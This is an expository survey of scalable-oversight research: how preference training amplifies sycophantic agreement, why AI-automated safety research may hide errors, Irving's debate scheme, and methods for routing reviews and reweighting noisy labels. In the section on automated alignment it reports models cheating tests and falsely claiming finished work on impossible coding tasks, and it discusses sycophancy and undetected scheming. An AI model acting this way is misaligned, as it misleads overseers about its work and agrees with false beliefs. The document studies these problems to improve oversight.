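Imagine that annotators choose the agreeing answer over a correction 60% of the time, whichever two answers they see. Under the choice formula behind RLHF, the agreeing answers then get a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Each unit of training strength multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5:

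| Training strength *k* | 60% prefer agreement, AI starts at 20% | 60% prefer agreement, AI starts at 1% | 40% prefer agreement, AI starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 1.5% | 14% |
| 3 | 46% | 3.3% | 7% |
| 10 | 94% | 37% | 0.4% |

Annotators who only slightly favor agreement can therefore produce an AI that agrees with false beliefs nearly every time. A slight preference against agreement nearly eliminates the problem. An AI that almost never agreed before training changes much less, unless the training is strong.

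How often annotators prefer agreement isn't enough to predict whether training will make an AI agree more. Suppose that in nine cases out of ten, 60% of annotators prefer the agreeing answer to the correction, but in the tenth the correction is so clear that 98% prefer it. Annotators then choose agreement 54% of the time overall. But the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 3.89 = −0.02, so corrections get a slightly higher average reward and weak training will make the AI agree less. Shapira and colleagues proved that the sign of this average determines the sign of the reward gap whenever the choice formula fits the annotators' preferences. Strong training can reverse the direction, because its effect depends mostly on the few answers with the highest rewards.

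To see how often public reward models favor agreement, researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the AI's answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored them with the models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, so the models favored the corrections on most questions.

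The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. The more answers it wrote, the more often the chosen answer agreed with the user on questions where the reward had favored agreement, and the less often on the others. This is partly expected, because the same kind of reward was used to sort the questions and to choose the answers. But the answers used for sorting came from a different model, so the gap carried over to new answers.

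A developer can measure the gap before training to predict which questions the model is likely to answer worse afterward. But the experiments don't show what causes the gap. A reward model might score agreement higher because annotators preferred it, or because the model can't distinguish true answers from false ones. The proof that links the gap to the annotators also assumes unlimited data.

If annotators favor their own beliefs, people who label answers to their own questions should be more biased than people who label answers to someone else's. Shapira and colleagues predict this but haven't tested it. A developer could test it by randomly assigning half of the questions to the people who wrote them for labeling, and the rest to other annotators.

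They also derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops agreement from increasing. In the 60% example, the correction subtracts 0.41 from the reward of every answer that agrees with a user who is wrong. The developer needs a program that recognizes such answers, and training may then exploit the cases the program misses.

### Mistakes in AI research on AI safety

Some developers hope to use AI agents to do much of the research on making later AIs safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that this could go badly wrong even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. The research would have to end in an overall estimate of how likely the next AI is to be scheming. They expect that estimate to contain mistakes that nobody notices, for these reasons:

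- People judge some of the necessary questions badly, such as how much an experiment on a small model says about a much more capable one.
- Agents trained on people's feedback will mostly make the mistakes that people miss.
- Some of the agents' mistakes won't resemble human ones, so reviewers won't know to look for them.
- The agents will share mistakes, because they share training data and internal weights.
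- They may produce more research than people can check, including arguments that people can't follow.
- If the estimate is wrong, developers may find out only after deploying a dangerous AI.

The researchers in *TASTE* agreed with each other at a near-chance rate, which gives some support to the claim that people judge such questions badly. But their disagreement shows only that some of them were wrong. Training on their feedback would amplify errors that they all made in the same direction, and the disagreement is not evidence of those. Bowkis and colleagues also point to physicists' long belief in the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light. Such examples show that whole fields can share a mistake, but not how often they do.

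The selection calculation supports the claim that the remaining mistakes will be the ones that people miss, if developers train the agents on people's verdicts about this kind of research. Even without training, review increases the share of mistakes that people tend to miss. In the first round of the example, the rare kind is 10% of the faults that reviewers receive and 57% of those they let through. This also happens to human research, since scientists need to convince colleagues and journals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI research will be more heavily optimized for approval. That seems likely, but nobody has measured it.

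A higher share of hidden mistakes also doesn't mean more hidden mistakes in total. The agents might make so few mistakes overall that their research is still more reliable than people's. This is least likely on problems that are too hard for them. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, and people could catch this behavior, but it matches the case where the AI has no sound output to offer.

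AI mistakes that differ from human ones are already a problem. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test file in a way that reveals the file's purpose to the AI being tested. In a real case, the scientists in Martin-Boyle's study mostly didn't look for invented citations until they had a checklist. Reviewers can therefore learn to catch an unfamiliar kind of mistake once someone has discovered it. A mistake that is both unfamiliar and persuasive is a harder problem, and an error model fitted to reviews of human work would give little warning of it.

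Shared mistakes matter most when developers combine many results. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next AI is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be one in ten billion. But if they all rely on one theory of how AIs behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false in a way that undermines them all, the chance is at least 5%. Human scientists share assumptions too, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. Copies of the same AI probably share more, although developers could reduce the overlap by using models from different companies.

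How much a large volume of AI output weakens oversight depends on how people respond to it. Reviewers who have to rush will miss more, but developers could review a random sample thoroughly and refuse to rely on the rest. Arguments that nobody can follow are a more speculative problem. A proof checker can verify a long mathematical proof that no person has read, but not whether the theorem's assumptions describe a real AI.

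The final point, about learning too late, separates this case from most science, where later experiments expose a bad result. Developers can still learn from failures of weaker AIs, which do less damage, but people may misjudge whether those lessons hold for stronger ones.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing parts of the argument on finished projects whose results the AI hasn't seen, or on questions that specialists can judge but other reviewers can't. A fair test of their main claim would compare the mistakes that reviewers miss in AI-written and human-written research of similar overall quality.

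### Arguments that survive unknown errors

If training keeps moving outputs toward reviewers' weak points, a developer may never have an up-to-date list of them. Geoffrey Irving's 2025 AISI proposal doesn't require one. Irving assumes only that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and looks for arguments that hold up no matter which questions those are.

In Irving's version of debate, an AI called Alice argues that a statement is true, another called Bob tries to refute it, and the outcome sometimes depends on a person's answer to a small question. To deal with systematic errors in these answers, Irving lets Bob overwrite some of them. Bob must choose which ones by a fixed rule that applies to at most a fraction ε of the questions.

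If Alice's case for a false statement depends on human errors, Bob can use his allowance to correct them, and she loses. If the statement is true, she needs an argument that holds up whichever answers he changes. With 1,000 equally common questions and ε at 1%, he can change 10 answers. He can defeat an argument that needs three particular answers to support her by changing one of them, but he can't defeat an argument that needs only a majority of 21 answers, all of which support her, because 11 remain after he changes 10.

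Irving says that if both AIs had unlimited computing power, Alice could win exactly when such a robust argument exists. The outcome with real AIs is less clear. Bob needs to know where people go wrong, at least well enough to correct the answers that matter, but the developer doesn't.

The reader who asked how to check ε was the computer engineer Wei Dai. Irving suggested either comparing people's answers with those of a stronger team or having developers raise ε until the debates stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. He admitted that the second option isn't great. If people are wrong on 5% of questions and useful work stops when ε reaches 2%, the developers end up with a system that works but isn't protected against all of the errors.

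A second difficulty from the same discussion is that a small share of all questions can include every question that matters in one debate. Suppose the person is replaced by a perfect oracle that can determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop. If Alice and Bob disagree about one program, only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on it. Bob could overwrite all of those and stay within his limit, so Alice could lose even when she is right. Similarly, 1% of all the questions people might answer could include every question about a particular drug.

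### Ordinary questions and debate questions

Even if ε holds for the questions people normally receive, it may not hold for the questions trained debaters put to them.

If people are wrong on a fraction ε of the original questions, and no question becomes more than K times as common in debates as it was before, they will be wrong on at most K × ε of the debate questions. With ε at 1%, that limit is 5% when K is 5, but it reaches 100% when K is 100 and so no longer rules anything out. In the example at the start of this section, two rounds of selection made the rare fault about nine times as common among faults.

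Developers may not know what the natural questions are, but they can record every question that trained debaters put to people. A stronger team could then check people's answers to a random sample of these questions. To be 95% confident that people are wrong on less than 1% of them, the team would need to check 299 answers without finding an error. The team would miss any mistake it shares with the people it is checking, and developers would have to repeat the check after each round of training because the questions could shift again.

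Bob's allowance also needs a limit that developers can enforce. He can't list his decision on every possible question, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy which answers to overwrite. Developers can try the copy on sample questions and reject it if it overwrites too many. But the copy has to know in advance how it would handle a huge range of questions, and Irving thinks that could be very hard.

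*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which Irving co-wrote a year later, describes two further problems with using debate to judge whether an AI is safe. First, debate breaks a claim into smaller steps that fit together by deduction, whereas a safety estimate combines many uncertain results that may share the same flaw. Second, some of the steps remain matters of judgment on which experts may disagree, and nobody can check ε on questions with no agreed answer.

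## Using error predictions to direct checks and weight feedback

A developer who predicts that a label is probably wrong can ask for a second review, choose who gives it, give the label less weight in training, or offer the reviewer help. Each of these can make the labels worse if the developer gets the details wrong.

### Spending a budget of second reviews

Suppose 1,000 of a developer's 10,000 labels are wrong, and there is money to review 2,000 of them again. An error model picks 2,000 labels that include half of the wrong ones. A random 2,000 would include only 200 wrong ones. The second verdict replaces the first:

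| Method of choosing | Second reviewer's accuracy | Wrong labels mended | Right labels spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error model | 95% | 475 | 75 | +400 |
| Error model | 80% | 400 | 300 | +100 |
| Random | 95% | 190 | 90 | +100 |
| Random | 80% | 160 | 360 | −200 |

If a share *w* of the chosen labels are wrong and the second reviewer is right with probability *a*, each review changes the number of right labels by an average of

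a × w − (1 − a) × (1 − w) = a + w − 1

A second review therefore helps only if the second reviewer is more accurate than the existing labels. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time improves the labels the error model picks, which are 75% accurate, but makes a random selection worse, because those labels are already 90% accurate.

But items that one reviewer got wrong are probably harder than average for the next one too. Someone who is right on 95% of ordinary items might be right on only 70% of the flagged ones. That reviewer would correct 350 wrong labels but change 450 right ones to wrong, leaving the data worse. The developer therefore has to measure the second reviewer's accuracy on flagged items specifically.

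Calling in a third reviewer when the first two disagree can be safer. With the error model and a second reviewer who is right 80% of the time, the two verdicts conflict on 700 items. If the third reviewer is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, the process corrects 320 wrong first verdicts and overturns 60 correct ones. The net gain rises from 100 to 260, but this takes 700 more reviews.

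In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report a large benefit from choosing which items humans label. They had GPT-4o label the pairs in HH-RLHF and trained a reward model on its labels. If the reward model strongly preferred the answer that GPT-4o had rejected, they treated the label as suspect. They reversed the most suspect labels automatically, replaced the next most suspect with human labels, and repeated the process with a new reward model. With human labels for 6% of the data, accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%, about 16 times the gain from the same number of human labels placed at random.

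The "human" labels in this experiment were unusually good, though. The researchers took labels from the existing dataset, trained a reward model on them, reversed the 25% that the model disagreed with, and treated the result as the truth. The simulated human reviewer therefore never made a mistake, and the reversals had removed the human choices that are hardest for reward models to learn. Real second reviewers would make mistakes, and their choices would be harder for a reward model to learn.

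### Dividing the work between people and AI

Many projects now have an AI label everything and send people only the items it is unsure about. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Their AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate 50 times. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the most common verdict. People recruited online judged the same sentences without help.

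| Who decided | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with AI confidence of 62% or less |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% right | 60.5% right |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% right | 71.3% right |
| People on the 280, AI on the rest | 89.3% right | 71.3% right |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but they improved the result because they judged only the sentences where they had the advantage. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

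The method's weakness is that nobody sees the AI's confident mistakes. By these figures, the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and about 125 of those (more than half) were above the cutoff, so they never reached a person.

Using several AI models doesn't remove the problem, because the models can make the same mistake. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), three language models judged whether company reports met accounting rules. The researchers prioritized the 8,839 items where the models disagreed for human annotation, and kept the 11,161 unanimous items for training without human review. If the models shared a mistake on 3% of the unanimous items, about 335 wrong labels would enter the training data. A developer could estimate the number by having people check a random sample of the unanimous items.

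The AI's confidence also has to be reliable. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) found that AI raters' confidence matched the spread of human preferences poorly when the researchers only asked for it, and much better after they trained the raters to match that spread.

A developer can also look for items that resemble known mistakes. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this with a pool of public preference data. They tested a reward model against labels that people had carefully verified. For each pair the model got wrong, they fetched up to eight similar pairs from the pool. For pairs it got right, they fetched fewer when its confidence was higher. AI models then relabeled the fetched pairs, using human-labeled examples as a guide. The largest reward model trained on the curated data beat every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks.

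That pipeline targets the reward model's errors, but the same search would work for people's errors, starting from the gold-labeled items that reviewers got wrong. It would be risky to copy one step of the later, automatic stage, in which Liu and colleagues kept existing labels without another check when the reward model confidently agreed with them. Any mistake the reward model had already learned would have stayed in the data.

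### Confirming a label or asking for a new one

A second reviewer can either say whether an existing label is right or judge the item from scratch. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, show why this choice matters when reviewers share a bias.

Suppose a label has a 70% chance of being right, and there is separately a 30% chance that a bias, such as a preference for long answers, favors whatever label is there. Reviewers confirm a right label 80% of the time if there is no bias. They also confirm a wrong label 80% of the time if there is. After many reviews, about 80% of reviewers have confirmed the label, which leaves two explanations:

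- The label is right and there is no bias: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.
- The label is wrong and the bias supports it: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

The chance that the label is right is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84%. This doesn't change if more reviewers confirm the label at the same rate, because that rate is equally likely under both explanations. A developer who ignores the bias and treats each confirmation as independent evidence will become almost certain that the label is right, even if it is wrong.

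A fresh label can separate the explanations only if the bias affects it differently from the first label. Hiding the first label may be enough when the problem is that people defer to it. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites a study in which seeing an AI's label made annotators more confident and shifted their answers toward the AI's, but did not make them faster. But if the bias is toward long answers, a new annotator who sees the same two answers may well repeat the mistake.

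JABER is a program that decides whether to accept a label, check it, replace it, send it to a final judge or leave it unresolved. It cut the total cost of errors and reviews by about 10% compared with a version that looked only one step ahead. But the reviewers in that test were simulated, and a further test used AI judges, so we don't know how well it would work with human reviewers.

The program's decisions also depend on the penalty the developer sets for a mistake. In one simulation, a wrong label carried 20 times the penalty of a check, and the policy with the lowest total penalty was to accept every label immediately, even though 30% were wrong. When the penalty for a wrong label was four times as high, the program let through only 8%.

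### Choosing the reviewer

It seems natural to give each item to whoever is most likely to judge it correctly. When good reviewers are scarce, it's better to send them where they make the most difference. Suppose a specialist and a generalist each have time for 100 code changes:

| | Right on routine changes | Right on security changes |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 95% | 85% |
| Generalist | 90% | 60% |

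The pair gets 175 of 200 verdicts right if the specialist takes the security changes and 155 if she takes the routine ones, even though she is more accurate on routine changes.

To fill in such a table, the developer needs gold labels for each reviewer on each kind of work. Systems that learn whom to ask usually need every expert's answer on every training example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo and Mohri, 2025) presents algorithms that ask only some of the experts about each example, and reports much lower costs with no loss of accuracy. The method assumes that the right answers are known during training, so it saves reviewers' time but doesn't reduce the number of gold labels needed.

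Seniority is a poor substitute for the table, since stronger chess players blundered more often in some positions.

### Counting confident judgments for more

When several reviewers judge an item, the developer can give more weight to those who are more likely to be right. If there are two possible answers, both equally likely beforehand, and the reviewers make mistakes independently, the best weight for a reviewer who is right with probability *p* is ln(p / (1 − p)). This gives a weight of 2.2 to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time and 0.85 to one who is right 70% of the time, so one 90% reviewer should outvote two 70% reviewers but not three.

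The value of *p* for each judgment could come from the person's stated confidence, but overconfidence makes the weights far too large. Someone who claims to be 95% sure but is right 75% of the time gets a weight of 2.9 instead of 1.1.

A 2010 experiment by Bahador Bahrami and colleagues is the best-known evidence that people can usefully combine their confidence. As *Joint perceptual decision-making* describes it, two people each saw two displays of six striped patches, for less than a tenth of a second per display, and said which display contained a patch with stronger contrast. If they disagreed, they talked for as long as they liked and gave a joint answer. According to *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, the pairs did significantly better than their better member.

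Bahrami and colleagues explained this with a model in which partners tell each other how confident they are and go with the stronger feeling. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* illustrates the idea with two cricket umpires who disagree about a bowler's foot. If s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> measure how sensitive each person is to the difference in contrast, the pair's sensitivity is

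(s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>) / √2

Two partners who each have a sensitivity of 1 reach 1.41 together. Partners with sensitivities of 1 and 0.3 reach only 0.92, less than the better partner would reach alone, because the pair gives too much weight to the weaker partner's confidence. A developer who had measured both sensitivities could combine the partners' judgments to reach √(1² + 0.3²) = 1.04.

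Later researchers tried taking the more confident person's answer without any discussion. *Does interaction matter* found that this worked well only when the two people were about equally reliable, and was much worse than discussion when they weren't. Asher Koriat showed in 2012 that the rule also backfires on questions most people get wrong, because the more confident person is then more likely to be wrong. Weighting by confidence can therefore make systematic errors worse.

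Comparing confidence between people is also difficult because the same words or numbers can express very different levels of certainty in different people, according to *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence*. A developer could instead compare each confidence rating with that reviewer's own average. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reports that partners' ratings drift toward each other over time, so recording confidence before any discussion would also help.

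Selecting labels by confidence has had some success with AI annotators. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small model labeled data for training a larger one. Training on only the 30% of labels the small model was most confident about gave an average score of 70.0%, compared with 66.7% for all its labels and 65.7% for human labels. The confident labels may mostly belong to easy pairs, so the result doesn't show that the small model is better than people on hard ones.

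### Changing how much a label counts in training

A developer with only one judgment per item can still give that judgment less weight in training. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests giving labels less weight if the annotator is inconsistent or the answer depends on how the question is worded. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses estimates of annotators' reliability and how much they agree on each comparison. Both approaches mainly reduce random error, because consistently biased annotators would keep full weight. An expert who correctly disagrees with the majority might also be given less weight.

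Other methods change the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small. If annotators reverse their true preference with a known probability ε, the developer can replace the loss for each label with

[(1 − ε) × loss for the label − ε × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this equals the loss the developer would have got from labels with no reversals. Roitman (2026) presents this correction as Robust DPO in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. It fails at ε = 50%, where the formula divides by zero, because labels reversed half the time carry no information.

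Using one value of ε for every item works for random slips, but it can make a systematic error worse. The correction turns an observed share of votes *v* into (v − ε) / (1 − 2ε). With ε at 10%:

| Votes for the better answer | Share after correction |
|---|---|
| 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 25% |

When an item misleads most annotators, the correction treats the few correct votes as mistakes and moves the estimate further toward the wrong answer.

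Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, instead estimate ε separately for each pair of answers. They use the lengths of the answers, how predictable the text is to the language model, and how strongly the model prefers one answer. If *p* is the chance that the annotator truly prefers an answer, the chance of seeing that label is

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

When ε is above 50%, training on this formula pushes the model toward the answer the annotator rejected. *PLC-DPO* (2026) points out that most other methods give doubtful labels less influence or remove them, but don't reverse them.

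The researchers tested the method on a small model by reversing some labels in a public dataset. With 40% reversed, the method picked the better answer 70.8% of the time, compared with 51.9% for ordinary training and 54.1% for the best alternative. But the researchers chose which labels to reverse with a formula that used the same kinds of features the method examines, and real annotators are unlikely to be so predictable.

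When the researchers added no errors, the test closest to real use, the method still had the highest accuracy (73.1%, against 70.8% for the next best). But the trained model's answers beat the starting model's answers 66.9% of the time, no better than the 67.0% after ordinary training.

A developer could instead use gold labels to estimate ε for each kind of item, or choose weights that improve results on a trusted set. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights individual examples of human preferences for a particular target dataset. If the people who labeled the target dataset have the same bias as those who labeled the training examples, the weights will preserve that bias.

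### Deciding where to offer AI help

A developer can also use an error model to decide which reviewers get help and on which items. The main difficulty, which Bridgers (2024) described in the talk *Scalable Oversight*, is that an assistant can raise people's average accuracy while making them worse on the items it gets wrong. People may also ignore it when it's right. The Google DeepMind team was studying this difficulty with a fact-checking assistant but had no results to report yet.

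The later study by Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help on sentences where the AI was unsure. Showing people only the search results and quotations from the sources worked best. When the AI's verdict was right, this help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without help and 64.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right (86%), but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing the AI's arguments for two opposing verdicts neither helped nor hurt. Sekwenz and colleagues had better results with arguments for and against several laws. The arguments in the DeepMind study were very long, and the model wasn't trained to argue both sides, so the results may not conflict.

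The best kind of help depends on which items people review. Suppose that seeing the AI's verdict raises accuracy by 15 percentage points when the AI is right and lowers it by 25 when the AI is wrong. If people review everything and the AI is right 87.7% of the time, the help raises average accuracy by about 10 points. If they review only the uncertain items, where the AI is right 60.5% of the time, the help lowers it by about 1 point. A developer who tests an assistant on ordinary items and then uses it on uncertain ones may choose the wrong design.

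Combining evidence-only help with routing raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, from 89.3% when people had no help. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because many of the people who got the help had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, people without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Routing uncertain sentences to them gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

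### Testing the error model

Developers can test an error model quickly with seeded errors, because they know where those errors are. But seeded errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors and also find 80 natural ones. If they catch natural errors at the same 80% rate, there were 100 and they missed 20. If natural errors are harder to find and reviewers catch only half of them, there were 160 and they missed 80.

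Seeded errors can also mislead an error model. If a program plants them by changing numbers, the model may learn to flag paragraphs full of numbers and overlook faulty reasoning. Planting more errors than usual may also make reviewers more alert. It's better to plant copies of real mistakes that earlier reviewers missed, and check whether the model also predicts errors that weren't planted.

For natural errors, the developer needs items whose answers can be established later, for example by running code in a test environment or by giving experts plenty of time to settle factual questions. The model should make its predictions before anyone knows the answers. The sample also has to include items the model didn't flag, or the developer won't learn which errors the model misses.

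Of the judgments to which the model gave a 20% chance of error, about 20% should be wrong, both among novices and among experienced reviewers. If novices get 30% of these judgments wrong and experienced reviewers get 10% wrong, the model will still look accurate overall when each group made half of the judgments. The developer would then send too few of the novices' judgments for a second review. Estimating an error rate near 20% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 gold labels for each group.

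An error model can also go out of date. The people in the DeepMind study improved between rounds, so a model fitted to the first round would have predicted too many errors in the last. Training the AI on reviewers' feedback can also shift its outputs toward mistakes the reviewers miss. Developers should therefore check samples of both flagged and unflagged outputs from each newly trained AI. If the flagged fifth of labels once contained half of the wrong labels but now contains only a fifth, the flags are no better than random.

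An error model can pass all these tests and still not improve the labels, for example because the second reviewers do badly on the items it flags. To test whether it improves them, a developer could randomly split a batch of work in two, use the model to choose which items get a second review in one half, and choose them at random in the other. Experts would then check a random sample of the final labels from each half.
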